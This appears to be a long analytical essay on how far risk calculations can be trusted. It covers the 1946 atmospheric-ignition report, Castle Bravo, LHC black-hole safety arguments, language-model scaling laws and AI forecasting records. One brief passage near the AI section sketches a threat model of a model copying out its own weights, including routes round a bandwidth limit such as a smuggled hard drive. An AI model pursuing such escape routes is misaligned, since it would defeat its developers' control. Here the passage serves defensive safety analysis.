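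This was a bounding argument, which aims to show that a quantity cannot exceed some limit without predicting its exact value. Konopinski and his colleagues did not need to know which reactions nitrogen nuclei undergo, because they counted every close collision as a reaction. They also did not need to list every way hot air loses energy, because any loss they missed would make the real safety factor higher.

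They admitted that the fire might spread in some less simple way than they had assumed, and called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Exaggerating the reaction rate guarded against errors in that rate, but not against a mistaken account of how the fire spreads. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had raised a broader worry earlier that year, before an underwater bomb test that he thought might endanger the oceans. He wrote that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might ..." far into new territory, which is the problem of unconceived alternatives.

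Later work supported the 1946 conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that no explosion could start a spreading nuclear fire in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains. Between 1946 and 1979 physicists discovered that protons and neutrons are made of quarks, and rebuilt their theory of the forces inside nuclei. A sceptic in 1946 who predicted that nuclear theory would change a great deal would have been right, but that prediction would have given little reason to doubt LA-602. A revision could have overturned its conclusion only by eliminating the safety margin or revealing a new way for the fire to spread.

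None of these calculations produced a probability. The best-known figure comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the wartime bomb project. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that he had resolved to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as preferring Nazi slavery to the chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

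The physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports asking Hans Bethe, who was central to the wartime work. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 per cent if the assumptions are right. To turn that into a probability of disaster, one also needs an estimate of how likely the assumptions are to be wrong.

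Teller thought this credence had changed over time. In October 1945 he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was no chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because physicists then had to extrapolate further from what they knew. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to draw this contrast, but the reason he gave is good.

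### Castle Bravo

The United States' Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, released 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts it at four to eight. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 people to excessive radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. LA-602 had argued against ignition of the atmosphere but had not claimed that large bombs were safe. It warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously.

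Most accounts blame the error on lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. When a neutron hits the other form, lithium-6, it splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons can make it produce tritium too. Ord and his colleagues use this as their main example of a sound theory combined with an incomplete model.

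Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), have since shown in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the usual explanation is probably wrong. They confirm that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. On the day of the test, a journal published one of the first papers on its reactions with fast neutrons. The paper's estimate of tritium production, which covered only one of the possible routes, was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated Bravo with modern programs, lithium-7 made no great difference to the yield, and a separate check at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but say that nobody may ever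 learn the real reason.

In the familiar version of the Bravo story, the designers failed because their list of reactions was incomplete. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the designers may have known about every process that mattered but described one of them badly. A forecaster who tries to avoid another Bravo by looking for missing processes would catch omissions, but not errors in how known processes are described.

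### Why the same theory succeeded once and failed once

The two groups were answering different kinds of question, which helps explain the difference in their results. Konopinski and his colleagues had to show only that one quantity stayed below another, so whenever they were unsure of a number they could choose the most dangerous plausible value. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate figure for the yield, so overestimating the reactions would have spoiled their forecast as surely as underestimating them. They needed to include every process that contributed much energy and get each one roughly right.

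A factor-of-two error like Bravo's would more than use up LA-602's margin of 1.6, but LA-602 calculated that margin by assuming that every close collision caused a reaction. Almost anything experimenters later learned about nitrogen would therefore have lowered the gains and widened the margin. The Bravo forecast had no comparable protection, so the actual yield could be higher or lower than predicted.

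Bravo's designers could have made a bounding argument too. They knew how much fuel the device contained and how much energy each kind of nucleus could release, so they could have calculated the yield if all the fuel burned, without knowing which reactions would burn it. That maximum would have been no help in designing a weapon, but it would have been much safer than the best estimate for deciding which islands to evacuate. The same theory can therefore support one conclusion firmly and another only weakly, so it helps to ask which one a decision depends on.

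### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The third calculation concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) assessed these fears for CERN just before the collider started.

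They began with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. A cosmic ray with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts collides as violently as two LHC protons do. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth's surface every second. The surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and the Earth is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the number of such collisions so far is roughly:

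(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) = 3.5 × 10²²

CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the collider's two main detectors over its lifetime. The equivalent of that whole programme has occurred naturally more than a hundred thousand times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

This argument does not depend on knowing what the collisions produce, because the Earth has already survived whatever they produce. The conclusion would hold even if current particle theory were wrong and the danger came from something no physicist had imagined. This makes it one of the few replies to the problem of unconceived alternatives that do not require anyone to imagine those alternatives.

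However, the argument works only if the natural collisions are equivalent to the artificial ones, and their products can move at very different speeds. At the LHC, two protons meet head-on at equal speeds, so anything they create may be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus that is almost at rest, so the products continue at nearly the speed of light and could pass through the Earth in a fraction of a second. The Earth's survival might therefore show only that fast-moving black holes are harmless.

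Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answer this objection in stages. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make black holes. It could make them only if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger over tiny distances. Even then, physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly through a process called Hawking radiation. They have strong theoretical reasons to believe in Hawking radiation but have never observed it, so Giddings and Mangano ask what would happen if it did not exist.

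Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, and any charged object slows down in matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes produced by cosmic rays up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes are harmless. A black hole might lose its charge, but the process that would remove it rests on quantum principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too.

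That leaves black holes that neither evaporate nor keep their charge. How fast one would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger form to its ordinary one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would get stuck in white dwarfs, the extremely dense remains of stars like the Sun, and quickly destroy these remains, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges, and those between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall into both.

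Like LA-602, Giddings and Mangano assume the worst wherever they are unsure. They assume that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. They also assume that cosmic rays consist mainly of heavy nuclei, which would create fewer black holes than protons would, although the evidence suggests otherwise.

The legal study *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out weaknesses in the evidence from stars. Neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs, but their magnetic fields can reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they hit the surface. Some white dwarfs also have strong fields, and not all are dense enough to trap a black hole. These points limit which stars count as evidence, but they do not refute the argument, because Giddings and Mangano had allowed for both problems and needed only some suitable stars. Still, the reply to the objection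 about speed is much less general than the original comparison with cosmic rays, because it requires detailed assumptions about how black holes move, grow and stop.

It also covers only a certain range of energies. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. They could rule out charged black holes completely, but neutral ones only in some versions of the theory. Better knowledge of what cosmic rays consist of would hardly have improved the limit from white dwarfs. They call the remaining gap a loophole and suggest that further observations, for example of very energetic neutrinos, might close it. The new collider's builders therefore cannot simply reuse the LHC's safety case, though the gap does not show that the collider would be dangerous.

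### How physicists misread their own bounds

An earlier debate shows how easily experts can take too much comfort from an upper bound on risk. In 1999 physicists assessed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, might create dangerous strangelets. One team based its safety argument on the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for 4.5 billion years. Kent records that the first version of the team's assessment described a "comfortable margin of error" for a case in which the evidence still allowed about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent criticised such remarks, the team withdrew them and stressed that it also relied on theoretical arguments.

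Kent explains why the Moon's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if cosmic rays would on average have created one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's history, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of none, so the Moon's survival cannot rule out a risk of that size. A risk shown to be below one in 10,000 could be zero, but if that bound is the only evidence, we cannot treat the risk as much smaller than the bound allows. Even a second team's bound of two in a hundred million, multiplied by the world's population at the time, would allow 120 expected deaths.

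The Earth's survival is weaker evidence still. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would find themselves on one even if most planets had been destroyed. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they tried to avoid this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most intelligent observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that the natural risk was below one in a billion a year, and the risk from colliders even lower.

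Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a basic error in this reasoning. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed. The date of the Earth's formation therefore gives no information about the rate. The evidence from the white dwarfs does not have this problem, because astronomers would have survived the destruction of a distant star and could notice that it was missing.

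### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a general conclusion from cases like these. A safety report that gives a probability of disaster is really giving the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability has another part:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

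Here X means the catastrophe happens and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

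P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report claimed. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the claimed figure smaller would hardly reduce the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. If we put that figure into the formula and leave the rest unchanged, the risk is still one in a million.

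Ord and colleagues based their estimate of one in a thousand on the rate at which journals retract papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so they regard this as a minimum. They also looked at arithmetic in hospitals, where 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dose error even though lives depend on getting the dose right. Small risks of error add up over a long argument. One safety paper on RHIC had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the paper would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

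Ord and his colleagues separate three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the model may be a poor application of the theory, or someone may calculate wrongly. When Lord Kelvin estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. They count this as a failure of theory, which more careful arithmetic would not have fixed. Confusing metric and imperial units is a calculation error, which a better theory would not correct.

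Medical papers may be a poor guide to a physics calculation that hostile readers have searched for errors. The other number in the example, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is even less well supported. The paper calls it the hardest part to estimate and uses one in a thousand purely as an illustration. A flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. The LHC could destroy the Earth through a black hole only if space had extra dimensions of the right kind and physicists were wrong about both evaporation and the loss of charge. Someone who thinks this combination extremely unlikely can accept the formula and still estimate a risk far below one in a million.

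Their paper shows that an argument can contain errors and still reach a true conclusion. They cite the lithium-7 explanation of Castle Bravo, which Bates and Chadwick reject, and they present Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning as a correction to earlier work, although Kent found that it was also mistaken. Neither error damages their main point, and the second, if anything, supports it. But P(X|not A) is hard to estimate because a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

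Ord and his colleagues discuss several objections to their reasoning. One is that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the estimated risk as raise it. They agree that this is true in general, but when a disaster is already reported to be almost impossible, the probability can hardly fall further. Another is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. A third is that their argument may itself be flawed. They reply that even a 10 per cent chance that it is right would raise the one-in-a-billion figure to about one in ten million.

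They found it hard to justify the LHC by this standard. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had yet argued for a figure that low. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had already called even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high when the stakes are global. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that is almost no evidence about risks this small.

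They do think extra arguments can help, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for supplying several. The benefit depends on how likely the arguments are to fail together. If three arguments each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. If all three relied on the same assumption, the chance could still be one in a thousand. The arguments about black holes are relatively unlikely to fail together, because one relies on quantum theory, another on how charged objects slow down in matter, and the last on the ages of stars.

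### The same precedents in arguments about AI

People who worry about advanced AI often cite these cases. In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely powerful AI would escape human control. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a report in *The Guardian*, Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* also compares the proposal to the work done before Trinity. But the figure of three in a million, from Compton's remark to Pearl Buck, was the least well-founded part of that work. The reassurance came from the energy balance, and a probability published by an AI company would not provide similar reassurance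 without a comparable argument behind it.

Other uses of the story get the history wrong. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in a comment republished by the centre that physicists had shown ignition to be impossible only after Trinity, and that people should assess the risks of AI and gene editing in advance. His advice is sensible, but his history conflicts with evidence that physicists had worked on the problem during the war. In 2026 a commenter used the story to support "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which AI company employees called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. According to the reply *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, physicists did raise the alarm at Los Alamos, but the best-known detail, in which the laboratory's director tells the general in charge that the chances are "near zero", is a dramatisation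 at best.

The formula of Ord and colleagues also applies differently to AI. It raised the estimate of the LHC's risk a thousandfold because the claimed risk was minute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and argues that worries about absurdly small risks are therefore beside the point. But a high estimate can fall when we allow for a flawed argument. If someone gives Tegmark's reasoning for a 90 per cent risk an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 20 per cent if it were not, the result is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5), or 55 per cent, which is more than a third lower than the original estimate.

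AI researchers also lack the two things that made the successful calculations convincing. Physicists agreed that a nuclear fire must gain energy at least as fast as it loses it, but nobody has found a quantity that an AI would have to gain before it could escape human control. There is also no natural evidence about superintelligent machines comparable to the evidence from cosmic rays. Most forecasts of how an advanced AI will behave are closer to the Castle Bravo forecast, because they depend on knowing all the important influences on its behaviour and describing each one well. A developer who lists ten ways a model might cause harm, and shows that each is unlikely, has not shown that harms missing from the list are unlikely too.

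Bounding arguments may still be possible for narrower questions. Suppose an AI model's file is a terabyte and the building's only outside connection can carry one gigabyte a day. Sending out a full copy would take about a thousand days however clever the model was, so the developer would not need a theory of its aims or a list of its possible tricks. The developer would still have to consider less simple routes, as LA-602 did for its own question. An employee might carry out a hard drive, for example, or a much smaller copy might work nearly as well.

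## Scaling laws for language models and their correction

AI researchers have no equivalent of the cosmic rays that reassured physicists about particle colliders, but they can forecast how well a language model will predict text before anyone trains it. They use scaling laws, which are equations that they fit to small models and extend to larger ones. In 2022 a team at DeepMind corrected the most influential of these laws, published two years earlier, and other researchers have since worked out most of the causes of the error. This revision is unusually well documented for AI research, so we can check which forecasts it undermined.

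### The 2020 law

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, that might come next in a text. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss would be about 2.3 if the model always gave the correct token a 10 per cent chance, and about 1.6 if it always gave 20 per cent.

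Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, the loss L fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The paper reports similar power laws for data and compute.

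Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must train a larger model on less text. Kaplan and his colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice when they chose the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

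At large enough amounts of compute, Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, because the amount of data they recommended grew so slowly. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and called it "many orders of magnitude away". They suggested that models might by then have learned all they could from text. Another possibility was that one of the equations was wrong. DeepMind's model Gopher soon used about 6,700 petaflop-days, well within the range they had estimated.

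### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the best model size at each. Third, they fitted a single equation to all the results:

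L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. All three methods gave a very different balance from the 2020 law:

| Source of the estimate | Exponent for model size | Growth in model for 100 times the compute | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|
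| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Second method | 0.49 | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |
| Third method | 0.46 | 8 times | 12 times |

Chinchilla was a test of the new balance between parameters and training tokens. It was trained with the same compute as Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large, varied collection of text. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0, and did worse in only four subjects.

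The comparison was good evidence because the two laws gave opposite predictions about which model would perform better. But it covered only two large models, as Hoffmann and his colleagues acknowledged, and it could not show that the balance they proposed between model size and training data was exactly right.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and his colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and the 2020 team had lowered it on the same schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time. They started from the raw exponent of 0.88, which the 2020 team had adjusted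 to 0.73 to allow for inefficient training.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune other training settings for each model size, with no schedule | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule made little difference, so Hoffmann and his colleagues had corrected the law without knowing why it was wrong. The more important mistakes all distorted the results for small models most. Leaving out the last layer when counting compute understated the total by about 10 per cent for the larger models but by about 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises gradually, was so long that small models needed extra data to get through it. Mistakes that affected every model in the same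 proportion would not have changed the exponent, which sets the slope of the trend. These mistakes did change it because they shrank as models grew, so the error increased the further the law was extrapolated beyond the data.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started instead from the Chinchilla equation and tried to recover the 2020 result. The 2020 team had not counted embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These make up about half of a model that has ten million other parameters, but almost none of a very large one. When Pearce and Song left them out and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They attribute more of the gap between the two laws to this omission than Porian and his colleagues do, but in both accounts the 2020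 law described small models fairly well and failed when people extended it to larger ones. The 2020 team had excluded the embedding parameters because the trend looked cleaner without them, so a clean fit to small models did not ensure that the law would hold for large ones.

The 2022 paper contained a mistake too. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and repeated its third method. The equation published for that method implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. The program that searched for the best fit had stopped too early, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explained why the published margin of error was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000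 training runs to justify. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter.

So the paper's main conclusion held despite a serious error in one of its three methods. The other two did not depend on the faulty search, but all three used overlapping sets of training runs, and a fault in those runs could have affected all of them.

### What survived

The correction kept the power law and added a constant, E, which stops the predicted loss from falling to zero. Some realists expect this kind of retention when scientists revise a theory.

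Scaling laws have also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models that analyse particle collisions. The law predicted the loss of five larger models to within 1 per cent, although they used up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit.

Kaplan and his colleagues had no theory of why their laws held, and admitted that this made it "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Theorists have since made some progress. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) uses a theory with fixed exponents to derive that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which agrees with the Chinchilla data.

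The recommended balance of 2020 did not survive, and its replacement is not secure either. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla equation goes wrong for large models with little data and small models with a great deal. It treats the two penalties as independent, whereas the 2020 equation had let them interact. Videau and his colleagues at Meta restored an interaction through one extra exponent, k:

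L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. In the two main datasets, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, but it was much closer to 1 in the original Chinchilla measurements. For one dataset, the old and new equations gave optimal ratios of training data to parameters that differed about tenfold when compute was ten times the largest amount in the data. The best ratio fell as compute grew in that dataset, but the fitted equation implied that it rose in the other. A developer who needs the right balance for a much larger model should therefore expect further corrections.

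Scaling laws are also underdetermined by the data, like the doubling curve and the cubic that agreed for four years and then separated. For each of four published sets of results, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for equations that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method produced. When they extended these equations to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of the spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible score still differed 75-fold.

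These factors would be smaller if they described the loss itself, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the 2020 law, reducing loss by 10 per cent takes about eight times the compute. Two equations can therefore give nearly the same forecast of how good a model will be but very different forecasts of when anyone could afford a slightly better one.

### From prediction error to ability

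An accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare skill hardly affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The model's average loss would fall by only about 0.0002. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

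Behaviour is no easier to predict from the loss. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but its output was about as toxic. Across 25,000 samples that Hoffmann and colleagues generated from Chinchilla, an automatic toxicity score averaged 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent and Gopher 29.5. The scaling law gave no way to tell in advance that toxicity would barely change while the TruthfulQA score would change a lot.

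Researchers have tried to add a second law that converts loss into test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that scores followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores on some tasks improve steadily as models grow, while others level off or get worse.

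Other results are more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. This helps a developer planning one family of models more than a forecaster looking several generations ahead, since developers also change their data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips loss and predicts scores directly from compute. Its average error was under 3 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute. However, the fit used only models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, so the method needs some models that already show the ability.

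*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses that limitation by giving small models hints, so that they score above zero on questions they could not otherwise answer, and measuring how their scores rise with the amount of help. The paper tests this method by forecasting the score of a model that got 25.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Based only on models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute, the forecast from a standard scaling law was 13 points too low, while the forecast from the hinted law was within 3 points.

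This is progress on forecasting abilities that small models do not show. But it requires an existing test, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Some forecasters instead extend trends in broader measures of ability, such as the length of tasks AI agents complete.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve describes this stage better than a power law:

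R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000 hours.

That is a much shorter extrapolation than the best ones for pretraining, and it holds only for a fixed method. Some methods that look better with little compute turn out worse with more. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before that change could have predicted the rest of the run well and still badly underestimated what reinforcement learning would soon achieve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that such curves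 are more reliable for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

A model's ability also depends on how much computation people spend when they use it, for example by letting it attempt a problem many times. Cheng and his colleagues compared success on the first attempt with success at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, reinforcement learning in mathematics raised one model's first-attempt success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. More often, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success but lowered success within 1,024 attempts.

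Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about one problem at the first try, but almost all of them within 1,024 tries. Training then raises its chance to 90 per cent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. It now solves about 45 at the first try, but never more than 50, however many tries it gets. The trained model is far better for a customer who wants one quick answer, but someone testing whether it could break into a secure computer system, given a thousand attempts, might find that it had become less capable.

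## Forecasts of AI in mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Scaling laws predict a model's error, but most people who forecast AI want to know when it will be able to do a particular task. Mathematics offers one of the best records for judging such forecasts, because forecasters have made dated predictions about it since 2021 and people can usually agree whether a model has solved a problem. Most of the predictions were too cautious, and some were wrong by decades.

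### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. Contestants on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. The first outcomes were known ten months later:

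| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the contestants had given a 90 per cent probability. The contestants had expected MATH scores to pass 50 per cent in 2025, but scores passed that mark in 2022.

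The contest had flaws. The average contestant stood to win only about $20 per question, and the platform sometimes limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record whose members did not have that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3 per cent in 2026.

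The jump came from Minerva, a language model with further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. When the contest closed, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so forecasters could not tell from past scores how much a model built for mathematics would gain.

Forecasters did better once they had seen Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked predictions he had published in July 2022. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6 per cent, close to the middle of his range. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter predictions, was slightly more accurate than his overall. Most of the improvements he had listed as reasons for his forecast did happen, but he forgot that larger models would learn from more data and that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Minerva. These omissions shifted his forecast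 in opposite directions, so it was more accurate than the theory behind it.

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a harder set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. OpenAI announced its o3 model while a survey about 2025 was still open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 had beaten the earlier respondents' forecasts before 2025 began, and that people who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers. The survey's median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

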